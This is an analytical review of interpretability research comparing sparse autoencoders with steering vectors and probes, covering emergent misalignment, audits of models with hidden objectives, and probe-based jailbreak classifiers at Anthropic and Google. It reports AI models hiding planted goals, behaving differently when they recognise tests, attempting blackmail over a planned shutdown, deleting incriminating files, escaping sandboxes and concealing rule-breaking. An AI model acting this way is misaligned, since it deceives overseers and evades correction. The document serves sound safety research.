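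In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features for Gemma-2-9B. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through the model and gave each feature the user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", that best predicted when the feature was active. They then tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Prompting scores improved too, perhaps because the simpler labels made the prompts clearer.

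SAE steering almost matched prompting at incorporating the concept, so its remaining deficit must come mostly from fluency and following the instruction. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage". Their method also needs labelled data, which gives up some of the SAE's main advantage. The concepts are also popular topics that an SAE is likely to have learned.

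Other researchers have improved the choice of features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and reports better steering than with the check Arad and colleagues used. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe work about equally well. Choosing features by their similarity to a probe uses a top-down direction to search a bottom-up dictionary.

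Methods that use sparse features sometimes score higher than those that don't. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers a model's answers towards six levels of an educational scale, from remembering facts to creating something new. Its sparse method had the highest *AxBench*-style score on five of the six. For "understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a similar method without sparse features and 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. For "evaluate" it led the similar method by only 0.010.

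Steering vectors have improved much more, because researchers started training them instead of subtracting averages. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. They trained each vector so that adding it made the reply with the concept more probable than the one without, and removing its direction did the opposite. In Gemma-2-9B, the trained vectors scored 0.892 at layer 20, or 83% of prompting's 1.075, but only 0.624 at layer 31. In the newer 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, they scored 1.269, compared with 1.547 for prompting.

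In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that a prompt, like a steering vector, works by changing a model's activations. They subtracted the activations without a steering prompt from those with it, and found that the prompt changes activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A standard steering vector makes the same change at every token. They therefore trained vectors for every layer to reproduce the prompt's changes, with a small extra component that sets the strength of the steering at each token.

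| Method on Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 concepts | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Vectors in all layers, strength varies by token (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| Vectors in all layers, constant strength (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 1.053 |
| One vector in one layer, trained to imitate a prompt (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 0.903 |
| One vector in one layer, trained on pairs of replies (Wu and colleagues) | 0.892 |
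| SAE features that passed a filter, on fewer concepts (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 |

Adding a single fixed vector in one layer can score from 0.322 to 0.903, depending mainly on how the researcher found the vector. The low score for difference of means in *AxBench* therefore does not reflect a limit of steering itself.

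The best steering method's lead over prompting is small, about 0.04. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompting baseline and got 1.079, so that score looks stable. On a test of formatting instructions with the same model, however, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Using both together raised the success rate to 93.1%. These steering vectors also learn to copy a prompt, so someone has to write a good prompt first.

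The difference in efficiency is also too small to decide between prompts and steering vectors. *On representation steering*, a 2025 blog post by Zhengxuan Wu, who led the work on *AxBench*, estimates the overhead of a steering prompt in a 7-billion-parameter model. With 4,096 tokens of context, a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory used for the context and 0.06% to the computation. A steering vector adds less, but a developer would hardly notice the difference.

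The better reason to prefer a steering vector to a prompt is that it is harder for users to override. Wu and colleagues took 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and tried to suppress the behaviour each rule prohibited while the user told the model to ignore its instructions. In the 27-billion-parameter model, steering away from the behaviour scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a prohibition placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. Without such attacks, prompting suppressed ordinary *AxBench* concepts better than steering did, by 1.258 to 1.031.

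Steering's advantage over prompting here is closer to a safety result than anything else in the *AxBench* line of research, because it appears when someone is trying to defeat the method. But the attack favors steering, since it tells the model to disobey its system prompt and the steered model had no such prompt. In a different attack, which put many examples of rule-breaking in the user's message, steering did about as well as a prohibition placed after the message. The rules also didn't concern anything dangerous.

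All of these scores also depend on choosing the strength carefully. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks, including *AxBench*, do not test whether one fixed setting stays reliable when conditions change. A company would have to choose a setting before seeing its users' requests.

### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A good detector may be more useful to a developer than a way to steer a model towards apple trees. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in which SAEs had to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma-2-9B. The final test data came from different sources than the training data and included jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The test therefore measured whether a detector would still work on kinds of request it had not seen.

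A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A detector built from one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One built from about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds.

To test whether the SAE had learned from the wrong sort of text, they trained new ones on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which lets the probe use every feature at once. It still did worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent when it compressed the activations, and choosing different features could not have recovered it.

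The linear probe's success on unfamiliar requests is good evidence for the top-down approach on a problem that developers face. The test mainly compared methods that use the model's internals, so whether the probe also beats a second language model that reads the request is a separate question. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs after this result.

Results from a single task may be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, each a yes-or-no question about a text. They tested SAEs with very little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They thought an SAE ought to help in these conditions because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn false patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers.

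With 113 datasets, SAEs will come out ahead on some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two toolboxes, one with only ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, and one with the same classifiers plus others built on SAE features. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best classifier from each toolbox, and only then looked at the test results. Adding the SAE classifiers did not consistently improve those results in any of the four conditions.

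The researchers also tested whether SAE features could at least reveal faults in a dataset, such as wrong labels or an irrelevant cue that gives away the answer. The features did, but the researchers later found that they could detect the same faults with ordinary probes.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that SAEs are the wrong tool for detecting a concept when labelled examples exist. They do not test circuits, because *AxBench*, the harmful-intent test and the study of 113 datasets all use SAE features one at a time or in small groups, without tracing how the features affect one another. An attribution graph explains a single output, so there is no obvious way to use one to classify thousands of texts. The results count against circuit analysis as a whole only indirectly, because circuits are usually built from features. They also don't show that circuit analysis performs as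 well as representation engineering on these tasks.

### The objection that the concept was known

The comparisons so far also use concepts chosen in advance, which favours supervised methods. A probe for harmful intent is trained on examples of it, while an SAE must happen to have learned something close to it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this explains most of SAEs' poor results. They accept that SAEs are poor at detecting or steering predefined concepts, but think they are valuable for finding concepts that nobody had thought to define.

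Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations that users complained about and 10,000 that they liked. A linear probe could learn to tell the two sets apart, but it would only give each conversation a score. Listing the SAE features that were more active in the first set would give the company possible explanations, including ones no one had suspected, such as that the chatbot apologises too much.

The argument is reasonable, and the fact that probes are better at known concepts doesn't answer it. But there are simpler ways to discover unknown concepts too. The company could ask a language model to read a few hundred of the conversations and suggest what the complaints have in common. Evidence for the argument has to come from cases where researchers did not know what they would find, preferably with another team working on the same case without an SAE.

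### Emergent misalignment

Researchers used both approaches to investigate why fine-tuning a model on insecure code had surprisingly broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful.

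In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to measure how active each feature was in GPT-4o before and after they fine-tuned it on bad data, such as wrong health advice. They listed the features that had increased most, then steered with those features to see which ones affected misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned model behave better.

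Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) got a similar degree of control without an SAE in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter open model Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice, sorted its replies into misaligned and aligned ones, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two groups. Removing that direction greatly reduced misalignment, including in versions of the model fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice, so the different fine-tunes had apparently changed the model in much the same way.

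Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated more of the top-down method in *Persona Vectors*. A user supplies the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", and a language model writes five instructions that encourage it, five that discourage it, and 40 questions, half of them for testing. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations under the two kinds of instruction. When the researchers fine-tuned models on flawed datasets, models whose activations moved further along the vector tended to show more of the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The researchers could also use the vectors to identify training data likely to produce unwanted traits.

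The same kind of vector is weak at producing a trait. Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on three open models with the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. On a 100-point scale of how strongly the trait appeared, difference-of-means vectors scored between 29 and 35, prompting between 72 and 96, and Heyman and Vandeputte's own best trained vectors between 84 and 96.

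The SAE approach took more work because it requires training a large SAE on the model, searching its features, and testing the candidates. A difference of means requires only some replies of each kind, a language model to sort them, and one subtraction. The studies used different models and measures, so it is unclear which direction gives more control.

Using an SAE took more resources, but it also gave researchers a description of what they had found. Soligo and colleagues knew that their direction separated misaligned replies from aligned ones because they had constructed it to do so. The SAE feature came with texts that no one had selected for the purpose, and these suggested that the model had taken on a kind of character. Chen and colleagues could name the trait "evil", but only because they had decided to look for it. This supports Peng and colleagues, but OpenAI's researchers already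 knew which model was misaligned and had the original to compare it with, and an auditor often has neither advantage.

OpenAI's researchers also reported a possible early warning of the kind developers hope to get from internal methods. In some experiments where only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active even though the model gave no misaligned replies to the researchers' usual questions. But the researchers knew which feature to watch only after studying models that had gone obviously wrong, and by then someone could compute a difference of means and watch that instead.

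The same researchers fine-tuned a misaligned model on about 120 examples of good behaviour, without using either method, and the misalignment disappeared on their test. A developer who has noticed the problem can remedy it with little data, so the internal methods matter mainly for noticing and explaining it.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

In an audit, investigators look for a problem without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at Anthropic. The researchers gave a Claude model an unusual goal, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that developers often use to score a model's replies during training. They wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others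 that it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to admit any of this.

Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, techniques for getting the model to talk about itself, and searches through the training data.

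People often cite this result as evidence that looking inside a model helps. Doing so may well have helped here, but the team that failed lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents that described the flaws outright. A fifth team with the data but not the weights would have shown how much the internal methods added. With only four teams, one unusually skilled or unlucky team could also have changed the result.

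Marks and colleagues then tried eight techniques themselves, already knowing the answer, which made clues much easier to recognise. SAE features about flaws in reward models were active on some ordinary prompts, so an investigator could in principle have started there. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own also worked, without any access to its internals. Because its training to keep quiet applied to the assistant's side, the model revealed more in the user's role.

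*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the exercise on a scale that allows proper comparisons. It has 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, planted in one of four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country, and the models are trained not to confess. A language-model agent investigates each model, and the researchers vary which tools the agent has.

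The agent did best with tools that need no access to the model's internals. The most effective ones had another language model write varied prompts for the suspect model, so that the agent could read many different replies. Tools that use the internals, including SAEs and steering vectors, helped with some models but were not the most effective overall. Several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's conclusions. Sometimes the agent didn't use a tool enough, or could not separate the useful output from the noise.

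Peng and colleagues would expect SAEs to do well under these conditions, since nobody told the agent what to look for. On this evidence, unsupervised features can help an investigator find something unexpected, but asking the model a wide range of questions usually works better. Concept directions, which need a named concept, were not the best method here either.

There are two reasons not to treat the result as final. First, part of the failure lay in interpreting the internal tools' output, so a more capable agent might make better use of them. Second, the prompt-writing tools could find the planted behaviours only because these show up in replies to fairly ordinary prompts. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular date or password could answer thousands of varied questions without revealing that behaviour.

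## What AI developers have used, and where they moved research effort

A developer auditing a new model has a harder job than the investigators in those experiments, because nobody has planted a fault and there may not be one to find. A developer's use of a method is some evidence that the method is useful, since the company must have the resources for it and think the results worth having. But use alone does not show that a method beat its alternatives, and outsiders mostly hear about the results from the companies themselves. The strength of the evidence in each case therefore depends on what the alternative was and whether the finding changed what anyone did.

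### Suppressing the recognition of tests

The leading case is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model. As training went on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked increasingly often that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave after saying so, so good test results might not carry over to real use. The researchers could have discarded every transcript in which the model mentioned a test, but a model might also notice tests without mentioning them.

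They first looked for what training had changed inside the model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version, then compared each feature's activity in an early version and the final one. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. On one set of invented scenarios, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" had increased more than any other. For that set, they measured the feature's activity only on the prompts, so it was responding to the scenario and not to the model's own remarks about it.

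They also tried a check that uses only the model's output scores for each possible next token. It takes the final model's score and adds α times the difference between that score and an earlier model's. If the final model gives a token 5 and the earlier one gives it 3, then α = 1 produces 7. This exaggerates whatever training changed between the two models. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its replies. The check supports the SAE finding without access to activations, but it can't switch off the model's recognition of tests.

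To do that, the researchers assembled 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, including four found in the comparison. They computed the other four by subtracting the activation for one prompt from the activation for another, using pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered against one direction at a time, at every token, in 100 scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

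| Condition | Mentioned a test | Misaligned actions in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | Over 80% | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered against one of the 14 directions | Less often for every direction | 0 to 8–9%, mostly 5% or below |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered against one of ten random SAE features | Less often, but by a smaller amount | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | Less often than Sonnet 4.5 | About 11% |

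A rise "from 0% to 8%" is therefore a fair summary only of the most effective directions. The random features are an important control because any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, and the random features did not. But the researchers matched them in size only to the other SAE features. The vectors from prompt pairs varied in size, so the control is weaker for those vectors. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effects they could without garbling the replies, which makes sense in a search for the worst case but makes the 8–9% a poor estimate of typical behaviour.

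The effect of steering also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from zero to at most a few percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some directions it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Later training had therefore improved Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

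The researchers could not have got these results with the simplest alternative to steering, which is to discard the transcripts that mention a test. That would have left fewer than 20 of the original 100, and the model behaved well in all of them. The researchers did not compare steering with the other obvious approach, writing scenarios that the model can't tell from real work.

It is harder to tell whether the steered model behaves as the ordinary model would if it believed a scenario was real. In the main example, the steered model deletes incriminating files during a maintenance window without reasoning aloud about whether it should, which is unusual even for misbehaving models. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that steering may have degraded its reasoning somewhat. They also can't rule out that the directions they used to steer the model mix recognition of tests with something closer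 to ethics. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a follow-up project that trains models to act differently in evaluations, so that researchers know the hidden behaviour and can check whether steering brings it out.

SAEs supplied ten of the 14 directions and the random controls. Most usefully, they also produced a list of what had changed without anyone having to specify in advance what to look for. They were not essential to the steering, however, since the file-deletion example used a prompt-pair vector. In a separate test with longer simulated conversations, at least two directions increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. Anthropic names two, an SAE feature and a prompt-pair vector. The researchers did not trace a circuit, but they suggest that circuit-finding methods might later explain the mechanism.

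Anthropic released the model and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. It concluded from the steering test that its evaluations needed to be more realistic, and it recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of testing before release. The finding changed how much Anthropic trusted its own tests, which matters, though less than a decision to delay or alter a model would.

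### Internal methods in later system cards

Anthropic kept using such methods. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it reports monitoring features to investigate cases in which the model deceived by omission. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, it lists SAE features, attribution graphs (a form of circuit analysis) and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

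The researchers also repeated the steering test on Opus 4.6. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic suggested that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or that it might treat signs of a test as one clue to a misuse attempt, in which case it would be just as careful with real attempts. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. He also notes that steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness. If so, the experiment removes only part of the awareness it is meant to remove and could underestimate misbehaviour.

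Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, has a full section on internals, which includes large-scale monitoring of activations during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that section by hugobowne, describes an automated pipeline that flags transcripts with unusually high readings. It also describes emotion vectors, which researchers found by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones made it take fewer. Few people would have expected this, and it suggests that making a model more cheerful could be harmful.

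Mythos Preview is also the clearest case of a restricted release. According to hugobowne's *Overview* of the card, Anthropic limited access because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, not because of findings about its internals. Earlier versions had escaped from sandboxes, stolen credentials and covered up rule-breaking, and the researchers found features for concealment active at those moments. The features helped them interpret incidents they already knew about.

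Interpretation of this kind can still help developers choose a fix. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. A model that knowingly exceeds its permissions needs different training, whereas one that misunderstood them might need clearer instructions.

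Evidence about model behavior also changed Anthropic's risk rating. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes Anthropic's rating of alignment risk for Opus 4.8 as "very low", unchanged from the previous models, even though Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports no new concerning alignment properties. The rating then rose from very low to low with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

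Outside readers have questioned how much the ratings depend on tests that a model can recognise. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates its models' awareness of evaluations, that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they judge. The criticism of monitoring written reasoning is the best argument for internal methods, which are the obvious way to look for unwritten reasoning.

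### Putting activations into words

Two methods from 2026 try to read those thoughts, and neither clearly belongs to either tradition. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) pairs an activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in English, with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have kept much of its information.

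With this method, Anthropic's researchers detected suspicion of being tested in evaluation transcripts where the model almost never voiced it. They detected it in fewer than 1% of a sample of real conversations, so the method does not find suspicion everywhere. But fluent descriptions can include invented details. For the Mythos Preview card, the researchers used an earlier verbaliser and treated a concept as well supported only when the descriptions mentioned it consistently across many tokens.

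Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the activations in the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts gives one matrix per layer:

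J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual final step produces a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In effect, each word has its own direction. If the direction for "fake" is (0.5, 1) and the direction for "lunch" is (1, −1), and we ignore a rescaling step, the activation (3, 2) scores 3.5 for "fake" and 1 for "lunch". The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to output from what it happens to output in one context.

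Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known scenario where an AI assistant with access to company email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, words such as "leverage" and "threat" ranked highly in the lens's output, as did "fake" and "fictional". The researchers picked 28 words and fragments that clearly expressed suspicion of the scenario and removed their directions from the model's middle layers.

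The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. In the altered runs, the share in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. This agrees with the 2025 steering test, which used a different scenario and directions from another method, so the earlier result is less likely to have been a quirk of one set of vectors. However, both tests used the same model, and the researchers chose the 28 tokens from readings on the same six versions, so this was not a test on new material. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

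The lens can also provide evidence in a model's favour. In an audit of Opus 4.5, an auditor returned fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented good news, which looks like a cover-up. But while it read the results, the lens's highest-ranked words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for an attempt to plant false instructions. Its reply was still dishonest, but an auditor would respond differently if the motive was distrust of the results rather than protecting Anthropic.

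Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned thinking passes through these representations, and they expect that well-practised behaviour might bypass them. Anthropic reports that when researchers block these representations, Claude still interacts normally and loses mainly its more complex reasoning. The lens is also limited to concepts that the model can express in a single token. Anthropic commissioned Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that these representations account for under 10% of a layer's variance. Finding no misaligned thinking with the lens is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

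Nanda, of Google DeepMind, contributed to the same commentary and reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He plans to try the lens in audits of Gemini and predicts that it will be "moderately useful", mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but he says the same of basically every existing interpretability technique. He found that the lens does have the advantage of working well with only ten prompts of 128 tokens each, whereas an SAE has to learn a large dictionary first.

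### Probes that screen users' requests

Audits happen occasionally, but a company also has to monitor millions of conversations for people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Top-down methods have gone furthest into products for this kind of monitoring. The usual alternative is a text classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reported that these classifiers blocked a wide range of jailbreaks but added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and caused refusals in an extra 0.38% of real conversations.

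A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate text classifier because the model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the open Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a text classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

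Training the probe took some care. Each example conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token as the model writes, so that it can interrupt. A harmful reply may open with a paragraph of ordinary chemistry, and simple training would penalise the probe for calling that paragraph harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t a weight in training of

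w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the average score at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. If a conversation had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 2, their weights would be 0.02 and 0.98. Training would then almost ignore the harmless opening, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation would count heavily.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information out of a model. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe beat a small text classifier and almost matched one about three times as large, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

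In Anthropic's final system, the probe runs on every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. Whether the system then refuses depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares this system with three that use only text classifiers. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

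| System | Running cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

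The new system uses an eighth as much compute as the best system without a probe, which is a large and convincing saving. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four, but the evidence for that is weaker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two text classifiers in sequence, they would have found between one and two, so the result is little evidence of which system is harder to break. The new system's refusal rate is well below the 0.38% from 2025 but higher than those of two alternatives in the table. The new rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it.

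Google had more trouble with probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which look much like requests from people defending computer systems. The standard linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 that contain an attack score 10 each while the rest score 0, the average is about 0.001.

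Taking the highest score instead solves that problem, but it can flag very long harmless prompts, because they have more tokens that might score high by chance. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that passes each activation through a small network, averages over ten tokens at a time, and takes the highest average. The added network means the probe is no longer linear.

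| Detector | Overall error (weighted) | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 2.0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the prompt | 2.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the prompt | 3.7% | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
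| Standard linear probe | 6.2% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

In the main results, the language models Flash and Pro did slightly better than every probe, although the paper in places describes its probes as better. The probe's advantage is again cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. The overall errors are small, even though each detector missed many attacks, because Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They chose this weighting because nearly all users are harmless, which is sensible for a product, but it means that a detector with an overall error of 2.6% can miss more than two in five disguised attacks.

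As at Anthropic, a combination worked best. When the probe decided clear cases and Flash read the doubtful ones, the error was lower than for Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The cost was roughly a fiftieth of Flash's. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, and that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

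These two systems are the strongest evidence so far that a top-down method has reached step four on a question that matters to developers. They also matched or beat cheaper text classifiers on test data, so price isn't the only reason to use them. But in both systems, a language model that reads the text handles the difficult cases.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted towards work of this kind over the previous year. In March 2025 it lowered the priority of basic SAE research after the harmful-intent test. In December it adopted Nanda's pragmatic approach, which includes trying the simplest method first. Nanda had concluded that near-complete reverse engineering was not getting close enough to its goal, and that researchers without a measurable task can easily mistake an interesting finding for a useful one.

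The Gemini paper followed in January 2026, with Nanda among its seven authors. It fits his description well, since it starts with a practical problem, uses a language model as the baseline and ends with a product. Two co-authors, Joshua Engels and Bilal Chughtai, had worked on the study of SAEs across 113 datasets and on the review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's later interest in the Jacobian lens suggests the team still wants tools for open-ended investigation.

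The Jacobian lens gives some support to the defenders of basic research, who had objected that the uses of such research are hard to predict. Gurnee and colleagues drew on a neuroscientific theory of consciousness and produced a tool that takes little compute and that auditors at a rival company want to try. Nanda finds the scientific claim, that models keep a kind of working memory, far more interesting than the practical one. But his approach also allows for research driven by curiosity, and the lens has yet to be proven useful in audits.

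The results from the probes support Nanda's view more than Gao's. Gao expects deep understanding to help researchers notice when a method is about to fail. But the team found the long-prompt failure by testing its detectors on the kinds of input a product receives, and it did not need to explain how Gemini represents cyberattacks to fix it. However, the same probes miss many disguised attacks, and neither company has shown that more engineering of this sort will solve this problem.

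A fair judgement of either approach would also count the effort it took, but the papers contain only indirect evidence of this. Anthropic lists three people as the core of its probe development, in a paper with 29 authors. Much of the remaining work went into text classifiers, infrastructure and more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, and a safety team would need most of that whichever detector it chose. Author lists are a crude substitute for staffing figures, because one person may work on several projects at once. Still, they suggest that a company with the data and infrastructure in place needs few people to build a probe, and that a small team at another developer could try the same thing.

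## How credit should be divided

The probes that screen requests to Gemini came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose leader, Nanda, is one of the best-known researchers in mechanistic interpretability. But the method is top-down, because the researchers chose a concept and trained a detector on examples of it. Supporters of either approach could therefore claim the result. Several other findings are just as hard to credit to one approach, and researchers have publicly argued about two of them.

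### Concept directions before either approach had a name

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, and Zou and colleagues introduced "representation engineering" in 2023. By 2023, researchers had been adding and subtracting vectors that represent concepts for about a decade.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks on word prediction, which gave every word a list of numbers. Differences between the lists had consistent meanings. Suppose "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (4, 1). Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, 2), and adding that to "king" gives (4, 3), which is where "queen" should be. The difference (0, 2) is a concept direction computed from one pair of examples. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field and its vocabulary, traces steering vectors back to this work and notes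 that linguists had used similar methods earlier.

Three years later, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender bias in word vectors. They subtracted the vectors in pairs such as "she" and "he" and found the direction along which the differences varied most. Then they removed that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles. Linear artificial tomography uses almost the same steps on a language model's activations.

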